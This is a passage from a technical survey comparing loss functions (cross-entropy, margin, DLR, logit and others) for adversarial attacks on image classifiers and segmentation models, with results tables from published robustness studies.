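The 2024 loss is the untargeted form of the clipped probability margin, so the failures of that margin are relevant to it. Carlini and Wagner attacked ordinary networks, which are often very confident, whereas Xie and colleagues tested only adversarially trained ones.

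### The averages in AutoAttack's evaluation

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with ordinary PGD on 43 l∞ networks, running every attack on cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR with 100 steps and five restarts. The table gives the average robust accuracy for Auto-PGD and for ordinary PGD at its best setting, which was the same for all three losses.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
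| PGD with momentum | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss lowered average robust accuracy by four to five and a half points, while changing from PGD to Auto-PGD lowered it by one or two. Croce and Hein compared the margin loss with DLR on each network and found that the margin loss was up to 21 points weaker and never more than 5 points stronger. They prefer DLR because its failures are less severe.

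These averages depend heavily on a few defences and are a poor guide to how much DLR gains on a network with ordinary gradients. The paper gives separate figures for 24 of the CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255, from one run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and five with DLR. On seven networks, robust accuracy was 8 to 89 points lower with DLR. On the other 17, it was only 0.13 points lower on average, and on eight of those the single run with cross-entropy was the stronger attack. The seven with large gaps were all defences whose published robustness fell by more than 11 points under AutoAttack. An evaluator who doesn't know whether a new defence is of this kind has good reason to try DLR.

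Gao and colleagues tested the scaling separately by running 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 with seven versions of the targeted margin z_t − z_y, each rescaled differently. The plain logit margin broke the most test images, 5,219 of 10,000, followed by the probability margin with 5,172. The DLR version came sixth with 5,078. It found only two adversarial examples that the plain margin missed, and missed 143 that the plain margin found. Gao and colleagues followed the usual adversarial training set-up, so the network probably had no unusual logits for the rescaling to correct.

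In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) ran Auto-PGD for 100 steps on 19 CIFAR-10 networks with the margin loss, cross-entropy and DLR. The margin loss was the strongest on 12 networks, cross-entropy on four and DLR on three. For most networks, the three results were within about three points of each other.

### When the logits are too small

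One network that Schwinn and colleagues tested has the opposite problem to saturation. Its logits are so close to zero that its most confident prediction has a probability of about one half. Its robust accuracy was 52.33% when the attack used cross-entropy, 47.78% with the margin loss and 21.33% with DLR. Rescaling the logits so that the largest has magnitude 10 lowered robust accuracy under the cross-entropy attack to 18.29%.

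Schwinn and colleagues suggest that the loss changes too little from one step to the next. But sign steps don't depend on the size of the loss, so the weights on the wrong classes probably matter more. When all the logits are nearly equal, cross-entropy weights every wrong class almost equally, and the attacker pushes in many directions at once.

Schwinn and colleagues' own loss, Jitter, rescales the logits in this way, applies the softmax, and measures the Euclidean distance between the probabilities and the one-hot vector of the correct class. It also adds random noise to the probabilities so that the attacker tries a wider range of wrong classes. Jitter gave the lowest robust accuracy on all 19 networks. Robust accuracy was 7.54% on the network with tiny logits, and on the others it was 0.03 to 2.3 points lower than with the best of the three older losses. Schwinn and colleagues tuned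 the amount of noise for each network on 100 images, an advantage the other losses did not have.

### Measured gains from rescaling

The 2025 comparison of T-MIFPE covers 30 networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, 25 with l∞ budgets and five with l2 budgets. Each loss was tested using PGD with 100 steps, momentum and a shrinking step size. T-MIFPE gave a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy on all 30 networks. The reduction was 39 percentage points on the level-set defence and between 0.04 and 3.81 points on the others. On 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks with an l∞ budget, T-MIFPE came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack, which uses far more computation. On the remaining network, robust accuracy was 47.05% under T-MIFPE and 39.76% under AutoAttack.

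Cross-entropy was stronger than both the margin loss and DLR on 12 of the 30 networks, including all five for MNIST, though by at most 0.97 points over the margin loss and 1.50 over DLR. Cross-entropy also did better on some of these networks in Schwinn and colleagues' tests, including ones trained with fast adversarial training, YOPO (a form of adversarial training that needs less computation) and MMA (a method that tries to increase the distance to the decision boundary). The pattern therefore seems to come from the networks rather than chance. Yu and Xu conclude that a loss that discards most of the logits can weaken an attack.

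There is little evidence that t* improves on T = 1. T-MIFPE was never more than 0.19 points stronger than MIFPE, and it was slightly weaker on both ImageNet networks. Wherever both papers test the same network, the figures for cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR match those in the 2023 paper to the last digit, although the papers describe different step-size schedules, so Yu and colleagues probably reused the earlier results. On several networks, MIFPE with the 2023 schedule did better than T-MIFPE with the new one, so the schedule may matter as much as t*.

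MIFPE's advantage over cross-entropy is better supported. In an ablation by Yu and Xu, plain PGD left 55.46% robust accuracy with cross-entropy and 53.42% with MIFPE. Adding momentum and a step-size schedule lowered these to 55.21% and 53.22%. Changing the loss therefore lowered robust accuracy by about two points, compared with at most a quarter of a point from improving the optimiser.

Rounding error probably doesn't explain most of this gain. Yu and Xu measured the gap between the two largest logits in a TRADES network and found that it never exceeded 10, which is small enough for 32-bit arithmetic to be accurate. They also repeated the attack in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and the measured robustness under ordinary PGD hardly changed. They conclude that higher precision is not a practical remedy. The result also suggests that rounding is not the main cause, because if it were,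 64-bit arithmetic should have clearly improved the attack.

A different explanation fits Yu and Xu's results better. MIFPE's scale is 1/Δ, so far from the boundary the scale is small and the gradient covers many rivals. As the image approaches the boundary, the scale grows and the gradient concentrates on the top rival. Yu and Xu plotted the logit gap for images on which cross-entropy failed and MIFPE succeeded. With cross-entropy, the gap fell quickly towards zero but stayed just above it, as would happen if the gradient still pushed towards several rivals near the boundary. With MIFPE, the gap continued below zero.

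The network with the next-largest gain after the level-set defence supports the same conclusion. It was trained with hypersphere embedding, which kept the gap between its two largest logits below 0.8, so underflow is impossible. Its robust accuracy was 61.43% under cross-entropy, 55.35% under the margin loss and 53.85% under MIFPE.

### Measured gains from the probability margin

Xie and colleagues tested 29 of the highest-ranked networks on RobustBench (ten for CIFAR-10, eight for CIFAR-100 and 11 for ImageNet), all with l∞ budgets and 100 attack steps. The probability margin gave a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, DLR and the margin loss on every network, under both PGD and Auto-PGD. Its robust accuracy was lower than the best of the other three by 0.03 to 1.56 points. The gain was largest on ImageNet, where it averaged 1.22 points with Auto-PGD.

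In the same results, the ranking of the older losses varies with the dataset. With PGD, cross-entropy was the weakest of the four losses on all 18 CIFAR networks, but on ImageNet it was stronger than DLR on eight of the 11 networks.

Xie and colleagues left MIFPE out of that comparison but included it in a second one, where it did better than the probability margin on 28 of the 29 networks when both used plain PGD. The exception was an ImageNet classifier that combines several models, where robust accuracy was 62.53% under MIFPE and 59.20% under the probability margin.

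The full attack, PMA, was stronger than both. Its first stage uses either the probability of the most likely wrong class or −p_y as the loss, depending on the restart, and its second stage maximises the probability margin. With a single restart, as tested, the first 25 steps use −p_y. The gradient of −p_y is p_y times the cross-entropy gradient, so each of these sign steps is the same as a cross-entropy step. PMA came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all 29 networks and took about 3% of the time.

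### Starting on cross-entropy and finishing on DLR

*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) uses cross-entropy in Auto-PGD's initialisation and DLR in the main loop. The initialisation computes a single gradient, averaged over several passes if the network is random. Auto-PGD's first step is 2ε long, so this gradient largely determines which corner of the perturbation budget the attack visits first.

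A refined version adds a few steps before the DLR updates. Each added step moves the image away from the tenth most likely class, using a targeted form of DLR with its sign reversed. The attack switches to ordinary DLR once the tenth most likely class becomes stable across the batch.

The table shows robust accuracies for networks of the same architecture, a 28-layer WideResNet. The attacks in the first four columns of results take 100 steps from one start. The last column is for the targeted version of Auto-PGD with DLR, which targets several wrong classes separately.

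| Dataset and budget | Cross-entropy | DLR | Switch | Switch, refined | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ 8/255 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
| SVHN, l∞ 8/255 | 68.27% | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 64.02% |
| TinyImageNet, l∞ 8/255 | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 31.28% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 128/255 | 84.45% | 83.86% | 83.68% | 83.65% | 83.63% |

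Most of the gain over cross-entropy comes from DLR alone. On CIFAR-100, DLR lowers robust accuracy by 4.5 points, switching losses by another 0.6, and the refinement by less than 0.1. But switching adds almost no runtime. The refined attack took 215 seconds on CIFAR-100, about the same as the attack with a single loss, while the targeted attack took 1,241 seconds.

The order of the losses matters. When Al-Najjar and Jelasity started with DLR and finished with cross-entropy, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 43.01%, much closer to the result for cross-entropy alone. Order also matters in the two-pixel example. A first cross-entropy step takes the image to (0.65, 0.65), where cross-entropy alone would stay. The DLR gradient at that corner is (10.4, −8.8), so the next step darkens pixel 2, and the classifier predicts class 2.

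### Why AutoAttack keeps cross-entropy

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, from one start.
- Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, against nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, also against nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

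The white-box attacks take 100 steps per run. Croce and Hein chose four different methods so that a defence that stops one would probably not stop the others. Across their deterministic networks, the targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind, FAB up to 59 and Square Attack up to 70. Square Attack helps against defences whose gradients are useless to an attacker. Against a defence whose activation keeps only the k largest outputs, it left 20.44% robust accuracy, while the cross-entropy attack left 39.99% and FAB found no adversarial examples.

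Cross-entropy is mainly worth keeping for attacks on classifiers with a random component, whose prediction for the same image can vary from run to run. An image that only just crosses the decision boundary may be classified correctly the next time. Maximising cross-entropy makes the probability of the correct class as low as possible, so the wrong prediction is more likely to persist. Croce and Hein tested nine cases with random defences on CIFAR-10. They averaged each gradient over 20 passes in only three of them, because randomness had little influence in the other six. Cross-entropy was the strongest single attack in all nine, ahead of untargeted DLR by 0.6 to 5.4 points.

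On deterministic networks, cross-entropy adds very little to a targeted attack. Al-Najjar and Jelasity combined Auto-PGD on cross-entropy with the targeted DLR attack on eight networks. The result differed from that of the targeted attack alone by at most 0.03 points, and the combination was sometimes weaker, which suggests random variation between runs. Xie and colleagues added cross-entropy attacks to PMA on ten CIFAR-10 networks and also gained at most 0.03 points.

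### Smaller differences under l2 budgets

Croce and Hein call the difference between the losses on l2 networks marginal but don't explain why it is so small. One likely reason is that they tested only six l2 networks, none of which had the large gaps between attacks that dominate the l∞ averages. On the five CIFAR-10 networks, one run with cross-entropy was 0.2 to 0.6 points stronger than five runs with untargeted DLR.

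The budgets are also less demanding. In the table above, the strongest attack lowers the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 l∞ network by about 25 points, from 92.44% to 67.29%, and that of the l2 network by about 11.5 points, from 95.16% to 83.63%. With fewer images at risk, a better loss could turn fewer of them into errors.

This accounts for only part of the difference. The cross-entropy attack failed on about 12% of the images that the targeted attack broke on the l∞ network, and about 7% on the l2 network. The proportions were nearly the same for a 70-layer network. One possible explanation, which none of the comparisons tests, is that a smaller budget more often leaves only one other class within reach. That would bring the attack closer to the two-class case, where the gradients of all these losses point in the same direction.

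## Aiming at a chosen class and transferring to another model

Making a classifier output one chosen wrong class, t, is harder than making it output any wrong class, especially when the attacker cannot compute gradients on the model under attack. Cross-entropy does worse in that setting than in any ordinary white-box comparison.

### The targeted step

The attacker takes −log p_t as the loss and lowers it, so each step goes against the gradient:

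x^(k+1) = Π(x^k − α sign(∇_x(−log p_t)))

The earlier derivation carries over with t in place of the correct class. The gradient with respect to the logits is p − e_t, and the input gradient is

∇_x(−log p_t) = Σ_{i≠t} p_i ∇(z_i − z_t)

A step against this gradient raises the target's logit relative to every other class, with the most weight on the most probable ones. In the two-pixel example with class 2 as the target, the gradient is

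0.4147 × (−2, 1) + 0.2780 × (−3, 3) = (−1.66, 1.25)

A sign step of 0.15 against it moves the image to (0.65, 0.35), and the classifier answers class 2.

The weights on the other classes add up to 1 − p_t, so the gradient shrinks as the attack succeeds, whereas in an untargeted attack it usually starts small and grows as the attack progresses. If all the logits in the example were ten times as large, the target's lead over the next class at (0.65, 0.35) would be 1.5 and the weights would add up to 0.18. If the attacker had the budget to continue to (1, 0), the lead would be 12 and the weights would add up to about 0.000006.

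In a white-box attack this costs nothing, because the image counts as a success as soon as the target has the largest logit.

### Why success on one model may not transfer

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a source model they have, then gives the perturbed image to a victim model whose gradients they cannot obtain. The two models' class boundaries differ slightly, so an image that only just crosses the source's boundary may not cross the victim's.

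Suppose the victim is the two-pixel classifier with a bias of 0 for class 2 instead of 0.2. At (0.65, 0.35), the source model predicts class 2 with a lead of 0.15, but the victim gives class 2 a logit of 0.95 and still predicts class 1. At (0.7, 0.3), the lead on the source model is 0.3, and both models predict class 2. The attacker therefore needs a lead on the source model that exceeds the difference between the models, which they cannot measure. An attack loss that fades after the first success stops increasing that lead too early.

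Simple targeted attacks rarely transfer to other models. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) tested a momentum attack on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images and an l∞ budget of 16/255. The resulting images made Inception v3 output the chosen class 0.6% of the time and Swin, a vision transformer, 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Randomly resizing the image at each step raised the rates to 1.2% for Inception v3 and 0.7% for Swin.

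High success on the source model is a poor predictor of transfer. In *RaPA*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) ran seven existing targeted attacks on ResNet-50, and each reached the target on about 98% of images. For each adversarial image, they then deleted the 0.5% of the model's parameters that mattered most to the loss. Success fell to between 16% and 51%, depending on the attack, while deleting the least important 0.5% changed almost nothing. The images evidently relied on a few parameters that another model would not share. Deleting important parameters also damages the network in general, which could explain part of the fall, but not why it was so much larger for some attacks.

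The models may also rely on different parts of the image to recognise the target. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared attention maps, which estimate the image regions that most influence a prediction. For targeted images made on VGG-16, the region VGG-16 used to recognise the target covered only 38% of ResNet-50's region and 25% of Inception v3's.

### Three regions of the gradient

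The most detailed study of how the targeted gradient changes during an attack is *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*. It splits the path of a targeted attack into three regions:

- The classifier gives some other class r a probability of at least 0.9. The gradient is close to ∇(z_r − z_t), so a step lowers the current answer and raises the target at nearly full strength.
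- No class has a probability of 0.9. The gradient is a weighted sum over the other classes, with weights that total less than 1.
- The target has a probability of at least 0.9. The gradient approaches zero.

The boundaries are a convention, since at a target probability of exactly 0.9 the weights still total 0.1.

The paper tests this with 1,000 targeted attacks on ResNet-50, each 250 steps long. One experiment rescaled every step to the same size to compare directions fairly. Cross-entropy changed the prediction to the target after 55 steps on average, compared with 80 for a loss that raises only the target's logit and 95 for a margin loss. Taking the sign of the cross-entropy gradient was slowest, at 116 steps. Cross-entropy also needed the smallest l2 perturbation.

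After the prediction had changed, the target's logit levelled off under cross-entropy, whether or not the attack used the sign of the gradient, but it could go higher when the attack used logits directly. Cross-entropy therefore reaches the target class quickly but is poor at widening its lead over the other classes.

### Why fading matters when only the sign counts

Sign steps ignore the gradient's length, so it is not obvious why a fading gradient should limit them. Dividing the targeted gradient by 1 − p_t removes the fading and gives the step direction

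∇z_t − Σ_{i≠t} w_i ∇z_i, where w_i = p_i / (1 − p_t)

The weights w_i are the softmax probabilities computed over only the non-target classes, so they do not depend on the target's logit. In exact arithmetic, a sign step would be equally useful at p_t = 0.5 and p_t = 0.999999.

A fading gradient can still do harm, for example through rounding, which also weakens untargeted attacks on saturated classifiers. Once p_t rounds to 1, the backward pass still lowers the other classes' logits but no longer raises the target's.

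The gradient's length can also matter when an attack uses momentum. The algorithm in *Everywhere Attack* adds each gradient to a running total without rescaling it, then steps according to the total. If a pixel's entry is 1 at the first step and −0.001 at every later one, the total stays positive for 1,000 steps, so a shorter attack never corrects that pixel. Other versions avoid this by first dividing each gradient by its l1 norm.

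The gradient's direction probably matters too. Cross-entropy pushes down whichever other classes are currently highest, and those are often the classes most similar to the target. Pushing them down may partly cancel the push on the target. Rescaling removed the effect of gradient length in the equal-step experiment, so the levelling-off there points to rounding or direction. None of these studies separates the causes.

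### The logit loss

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, replaced cross-entropy with the simplest possible alternative:

L = −z_t

Its derivative with respect to the target's logit is always −1, whereas for cross-entropy it is p_t − 1. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, each assigned a target class, using an l∞ budget of 16 brightness levels and steps of 2. All their attacks used momentum, randomly resized and padded the image, and smoothed the gradient to imitate small shifts of the image.

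| Source and victim | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Logit, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Logit, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 29.3% | 42.6% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 17.3% | 24.0% | 30.4% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | 2.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | 0.7% | 3.3% | 0.6% | 11.2% |

The losses perform fairly similarly after 20 steps, and most of the difference appears later, as expected if cross-entropy stops increasing the target class's lead over other classes. Earlier studies typically stopped at 20 steps or fewer, so they missed this. The margin loss did consistently worse than the plain logit loss.

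Li and colleagues introduced the Po+Trip loss in 2020 to solve the same problem by making the gradient grow during the attack. It transferred better than cross-entropy from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, with a 54.7% success rate, but worse from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, with 14.7% against 19.4% for cross-entropy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the growing gradient makes the attack overshoot.

The gap between the two losses depends on the target class. When the target was the second most likely class for the original image, cross-entropy reached it 89.9% of the time and the logit loss 83.8%. For the least likely of the 1,000 classes, the rates were 25.1% and 52.8%. Cross-entropy's lead on the second most likely class is doubtful, however. When *Logit Margin Matters* repeated the test, the logit loss scored almost the same as before, but cross-entropy scored only 77.4% on the second most likely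 class and 7.0% on the least likely.

### Logit calibration

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits so that the gradient fades later. With cross-entropy on ResNet-50, the target logit's lead rose quickly in the first few steps and then stayed flat, while the logits fell. One version divides all logits by a constant T, as Carlini and Wagner did against distillation. If the gradient would otherwise fade at a lead of 10, setting T to 5 delays this until the lead is 50.

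A very large T makes cross-entropy behave like the logit loss. All 1,000 probabilities become nearly equal, so the step direction is the gradient of the target's logit minus the average gradient of all the logits. That average is close to zero because the last layer's weight vectors nearly sum to zero. With T = 100, the transfer rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 was 72.3%, compared with 71.8% for the logit loss.

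The paper also tests two versions without a fixed T. Gap scaling divides the logits by the difference between the two largest, the same rule that MIFPE uses in untargeted attacks. The angle loss maximises the cosine between the output of the last hidden layer and the target's weight vector. These are the transfer rates after 300 steps, in nearly the same set-up as Zhao and colleagues':

| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 |
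|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 42.7% | 18.4% | 0.3% |
| Logit | 71.8% | 43.5% | 13.9% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8% | 47.5% | 7.8% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 77.0% | 49.3% | 11.7% |
| Gap scaling | 76.5% | 47.2% | 14.5% |
| Angle | 77.2% | 47.8% | 0.5% |

Calibration improves on the logit loss by about four to six points with the first two source models, but with VGG-16 only gap scaling matches the logit loss. For the least likely target class, gap scaling reached only 23.0%, compared with 52.4% for the logit loss and 62.5% for T = 10. An attacker who cannot test on the victim cannot know which version will work best, so the plain logit loss remains a sensible default.

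Some attackers train a network to generate perturbations for one target class instead of optimising a perturbation for each image. Across five ImageNet classifiers, including the source model, generators trained with ordinary cross-entropy reached the target on 80.2% of images on average, compared with 92.0% for those trained with T = 5.

### With stronger input transformations

Later attacks gain more from changing the image or the source model's internal features than from changing the loss. The best evidence on whether the loss still matters comes from Zeng and colleagues (2025), who tested each loss with and without a strong transformation. Their "everywhere" method cuts the image into a 4 by 4 grid. At each step, it picks nine blocks at random and pads each to full size. It then attacks these nine images and the whole image together, so that the perturbation contains signs of the target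 in many places.

The table gives the average success rate of attacks made on ResNet-50 and tested on four victim models (Inception v3, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Swin), after 200 steps with a budget of 16. "Suppression" is a variant of the logit loss that also lowers the scores of the original class and other high-confidence classes. Clean feature mixup (CFM) mixes features from other images into the source model's layers during the attack.

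| Attack | Random target | Random target, everywhere | Least likely target | Least likely target, everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 21.1% | 36.8% | 11.3% | 30.8% |
| Logit | 38.6% | 49.7% | 25.8% | 36.1% |
| Logit calibration | 39.9% | 51.3% | 26.5% | 37.0% |
| Suppression | 40.9% | 54.0% | 26.8% | 40.6% |
| CFM | 60.9% | 69.8% | 47.9% | 59.1% |

The loss still matters with the transformation, but less. The logit loss beats cross-entropy by 12.9 points for random targets, compared with 17.5 without the transformation, and by 5.3 points for the least likely targets, compared with 14.5. For random targets, cross-entropy with ten images per step does slightly worse than the logit loss with one. The choice among losses whose gradients do not fade matters much less. In the random-target test with the transformation, the logit loss and logit calibration differ by at most two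 points for all four source models.

Suppression does better than the plain logit loss, although it also pushes other classes down, as cross-entropy does. It keeps only the part of that push that is perpendicular to the main direction, so the push cannot cancel progress in that direction. This fits the idea that cross-entropy does poorly partly because of its direction.

*Logit Margin Matters* found similarly small differences with another transformation, which renders the image on the surface of a 3D object. Replacing the logit loss with cross-entropy at T = 5 raised average success by 0.8 to 4.2 points, depending on the source model.

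The gap between cross-entropy and the logit loss can almost close if the attack ends with a different objective. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) follows 160 ordinary steps with a short fine-tuning stage that strengthens features of the target class in a middle layer and weakens those of the original class, then averages the images from that stage. From DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, this raised the success rate from 11.3% to 50.3% for cross-entropy and from 37.1% to 53.2% for the logit loss. The starting loss matters less because the final steps use neither loss.

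*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also reports higher success rates for a feature-based method, CFM, than for two alternative losses. The benchmark ran 300-step targeted attacks from ResNet-50 on 13 models, including the source and five defences. The average success rate was 14.8% for the logit loss, 14.5% for logit calibration and 37.7% for CFM, and the strongest input transformation reached 56.6%. The benchmark probably understates the two losses, because they succeeded on only about 57% of images even on the source model. It has no result for plain cross-entropy under the same conditions.

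### With several source models

An attacker can also compute the perturbation on several source models at once, which makes it less dependent on any one of them. The choice of loss then matters mainly when the victim's architecture differs from those of the sources. When the sources included architectures similar to the victim's, Zhao and colleagues measured an average success rate of 87.7% for cross-entropy and 88.1% for the logit loss after 100 steps. When no source shared the victim's architecture, the logit loss succeeded far more often.

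They also tested images made on four different networks against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service, and counted a success if the target appeared anywhere in the returned labels. Out of 100 images, the logit loss succeeded on 18 and cross-entropy on 7, although each removed the correct label for 51. *Logit Margin Matters* repeated the test and got 16 for the logit loss and 15 for cross-entropy with T = 5. These samples are small, but the results are consistent with the larger experiments, in which avoiding the fading mattered more than how the attacker avoided it.

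No choice of loss has helped much against a robust victim model. In the 2026 benchmark, no attack that changed the objective, including CFM, made an adversarially trained victim predict the chosen class on more than 0.2% of images.

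## Models with many outputs: image segmentation and generated text

An image classifier outputs one label per image, while a segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as road, car or sky, and a captioning model generates a description one word at a time. The attack loss for these last two models is a sum of cross-entropies, one for each pixel or word, and the attacker tries to change all the outputs with a single perturbation.

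### One cross-entropy per pixel

A segmentation model outputs K logits for each pixel and applies the softmax to each set separately. The network uses the surrounding scene, so changing one input value can affect the decision at many pixels. If J_a is the Jacobian of pixel a's logits with respect to the whole image, and p_a and y_a are that pixel's probabilities and correct class, the input gradient is

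∇_x L = Σ_a J_aᵀ(p_a − e_{y_a})

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) write that an attack has to flip the predictions for 100,000 or more pixels per image, ideally in only a few steps.

The length of p − e_y is always between 1 and 1.42 times 1 − p_y. A pixel whose correct class has a probability of 0.99 therefore contributes a vector of length about 0.01, and a pixel at 0.01 contributes one about a hundred times longer. With a single output, a short gradient matters little until it rounds to zero, because the sign step ignores length. In a sum over pixels, the longest vectors largely determine the signs, and they come from pixels the model already misclassifies, where increasing the error doesn't help the attacker.

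The two-pixel example shows this if each pixel gets its own label. Let output 1 choose between classes 1 and 2 with the original weights. Let output 2 choose between classes 1 and 3, with the bias of class 3 raised from 0.1 to 3.5. Class 1 is correct for both. At (0.5, 0.5), output 1 is right by 0.3 and output 2 is wrong by 3. Their gradients are

0.426 × (2, −1) = (0.851, −0.426) and 0.953 × (−1, 2) = (−0.953, 1.905)

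The sum is (−0.101, 1.480), so a sign step darkens pixel 1 and brightens pixel 2, which makes output 1 safer.

| Sign step of 0.15 | Image | Output 1 | Output 2 | Summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.50, 0.50) | Correct | Wrong | 3.60 |
| On the summed loss | (0.35, 0.65) | Correct | Wrong | 3.87 |
| On output 1's loss only | (0.65, 0.35) | Wrong | Wrong | 3.40 |

The step that makes both outputs wrong lowers the total loss. A high loss doesn't always mean a wrong answer for a single output either, but with two outputs the mismatch appears even when each has only two classes.

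### Weighting the correct and the wrong pixels

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, split the sum into pixels that the model currently gets right and pixels it gets wrong:

L = (1 − λ) Σ_correct L_a + λ Σ_wrong L_a, with λ = (t − 1) / 2T at step t of T

At the first step λ is 0, so only correctly classified pixels contribute to the loss. Halfway through a 100-step attack, a correct pixel has about three times the weight of a wrong one, and by the last step the weights are nearly equal. Keeping λ at 0 throughout works less well because the loss excludes pixels the attack has already flipped, and some of them flip back.

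Their results also show how slowly an attack on the plain sum makes progress. They measured mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this divides the number of pixels that both the model and the label assign to the class by the number that at least one of them assigns to it, then averages over classes. A PSPNet network adversarially trained on the Cityscapes street scenes scored 28.79% under 10 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255, and 3.95% under 100 steps.

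Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, objected that SegPGD's sharp division between correct and wrong pixels makes the gradient jump whenever a pixel switches from one group to the other. They multiply each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between its probabilities and the one-hot vector of the correct class, which equals p_y divided by the length of p. This weight falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as the prediction becomes more wrong. In the example above, it is 0.80 for output 1 and 0.05 for output 2, which makes the sign step succeed if the attacker treats the weights as constants. The method also works for tasks where predictions aren't simply right or wrong, such as estimating how far each pixel moves between two video frames.

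Croce and colleagues tried two other losses. Masked cross-entropy ignores pixels that are already misclassified, so the attack may oscillate as those pixels flip back to the correct class. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label vector is bounded, and it needs no mask because its gradient vanishes as p_y approaches 0. They also reduced Auto-PGD's budget in stages, from 2ε to 1.5ε to ε, because attacks run only at ε sometimes got stuck.

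The published rankings of these attacks conflict. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked DeepLabV3 on PASCAL VOC with a budget of about 8/255. After 100 steps, mIoU was 6.79% under PGD, 2.69% under SegPGD and almost 0% under CosPGD. In tests by Croce and colleagues, CosPGD was not stronger than SegPGD in any of 18 settings. A 2026 comparison that used the same optimiser for every loss suggests that the optimiser probably explains much of the conflict.

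### The Tsallis loss

That comparison comes from *TsallisPGD*, by Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026). They replace each pixel's cross-entropy with

L_q = (1 − p_y^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

where q is a number that the attacker chooses. As q approaches 1, this becomes −log p_y. At q = 0 it is 1 − p_y. For any q below 1 the loss cannot exceed 1/(1 − q), so no single pixel can dominate the total. Its gradient with respect to the logits is the cross-entropy gradient times a weight:

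p_y^(1−q) (p − e_y)

With a single output, the weight would leave the sign step unchanged, so q matters only when the attacker adds up many outputs.

The length of the weighted gradient is roughly p_y^(1−q) (1 − p_y). The first factor suppresses pixels that are confidently wrong, and the second suppresses pixels that are confidently right. The product is largest at

p_y = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

The peak is therefore at 0.75 for q = −2 and 0.5 for q = 0, and it moves to 0 as q approaches 1. Lowering q concentrates the attack on more confident pixels. The weight is at most 1, so these pixels' gradients are never longer than under cross-entropy, but the competing gradients become shorter. In the two-output example with q = −2, output 1 has nearly 1,800 times the weight of output 2.

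No fixed q was best in every setting. On a robust network for PASCAL VOC with a budget of 12/255, pixel accuracy was 52.4% under cross-entropy (q = 1) and 31.5% at q = −1. On a robust network for ADE20K, a set of varied indoor and outdoor scenes, q = 0.5 was best at 4/255. Matyasko and colleagues therefore raise q steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack, a schedule they chose from six candidates using separate validation images.

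The table gives pixel accuracy for five of the 21 tested combinations of network and budget. Every attack used Auto-PGD with 300 steps and the shrinking budget. DDCAT is an early form of adversarial training for segmentation. Adversarial training of the networks marked "robust" started from an already robust ImageNet classifier.

| Network and budget | Cross-entropy | SegPGD | CosPGD | Jensen-Shannon | Masked | Tsallis |
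|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, PSPNet, ordinary, 0.25/255 | 22.1% | 14.1% | 7.9% | 9.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Cityscapes, PSPNet, DDCAT, 1/255 | 16.2% | 12.4% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| PASCAL VOC, UPerNet, robust, 4/255 | 89.0% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 88.7% | 89.2% | 88.7% |
| PASCAL VOC, UPerNet, robust, 12/255 | 53.1% | 35.9% | 34.6% | 38.4% | 31.5% | 30.7% |
| ADE20K, Segmenter, robust, 12/255 | 19.8% | 10.4% | 9.6% | 10.7% | 9.8% | 9.1% |

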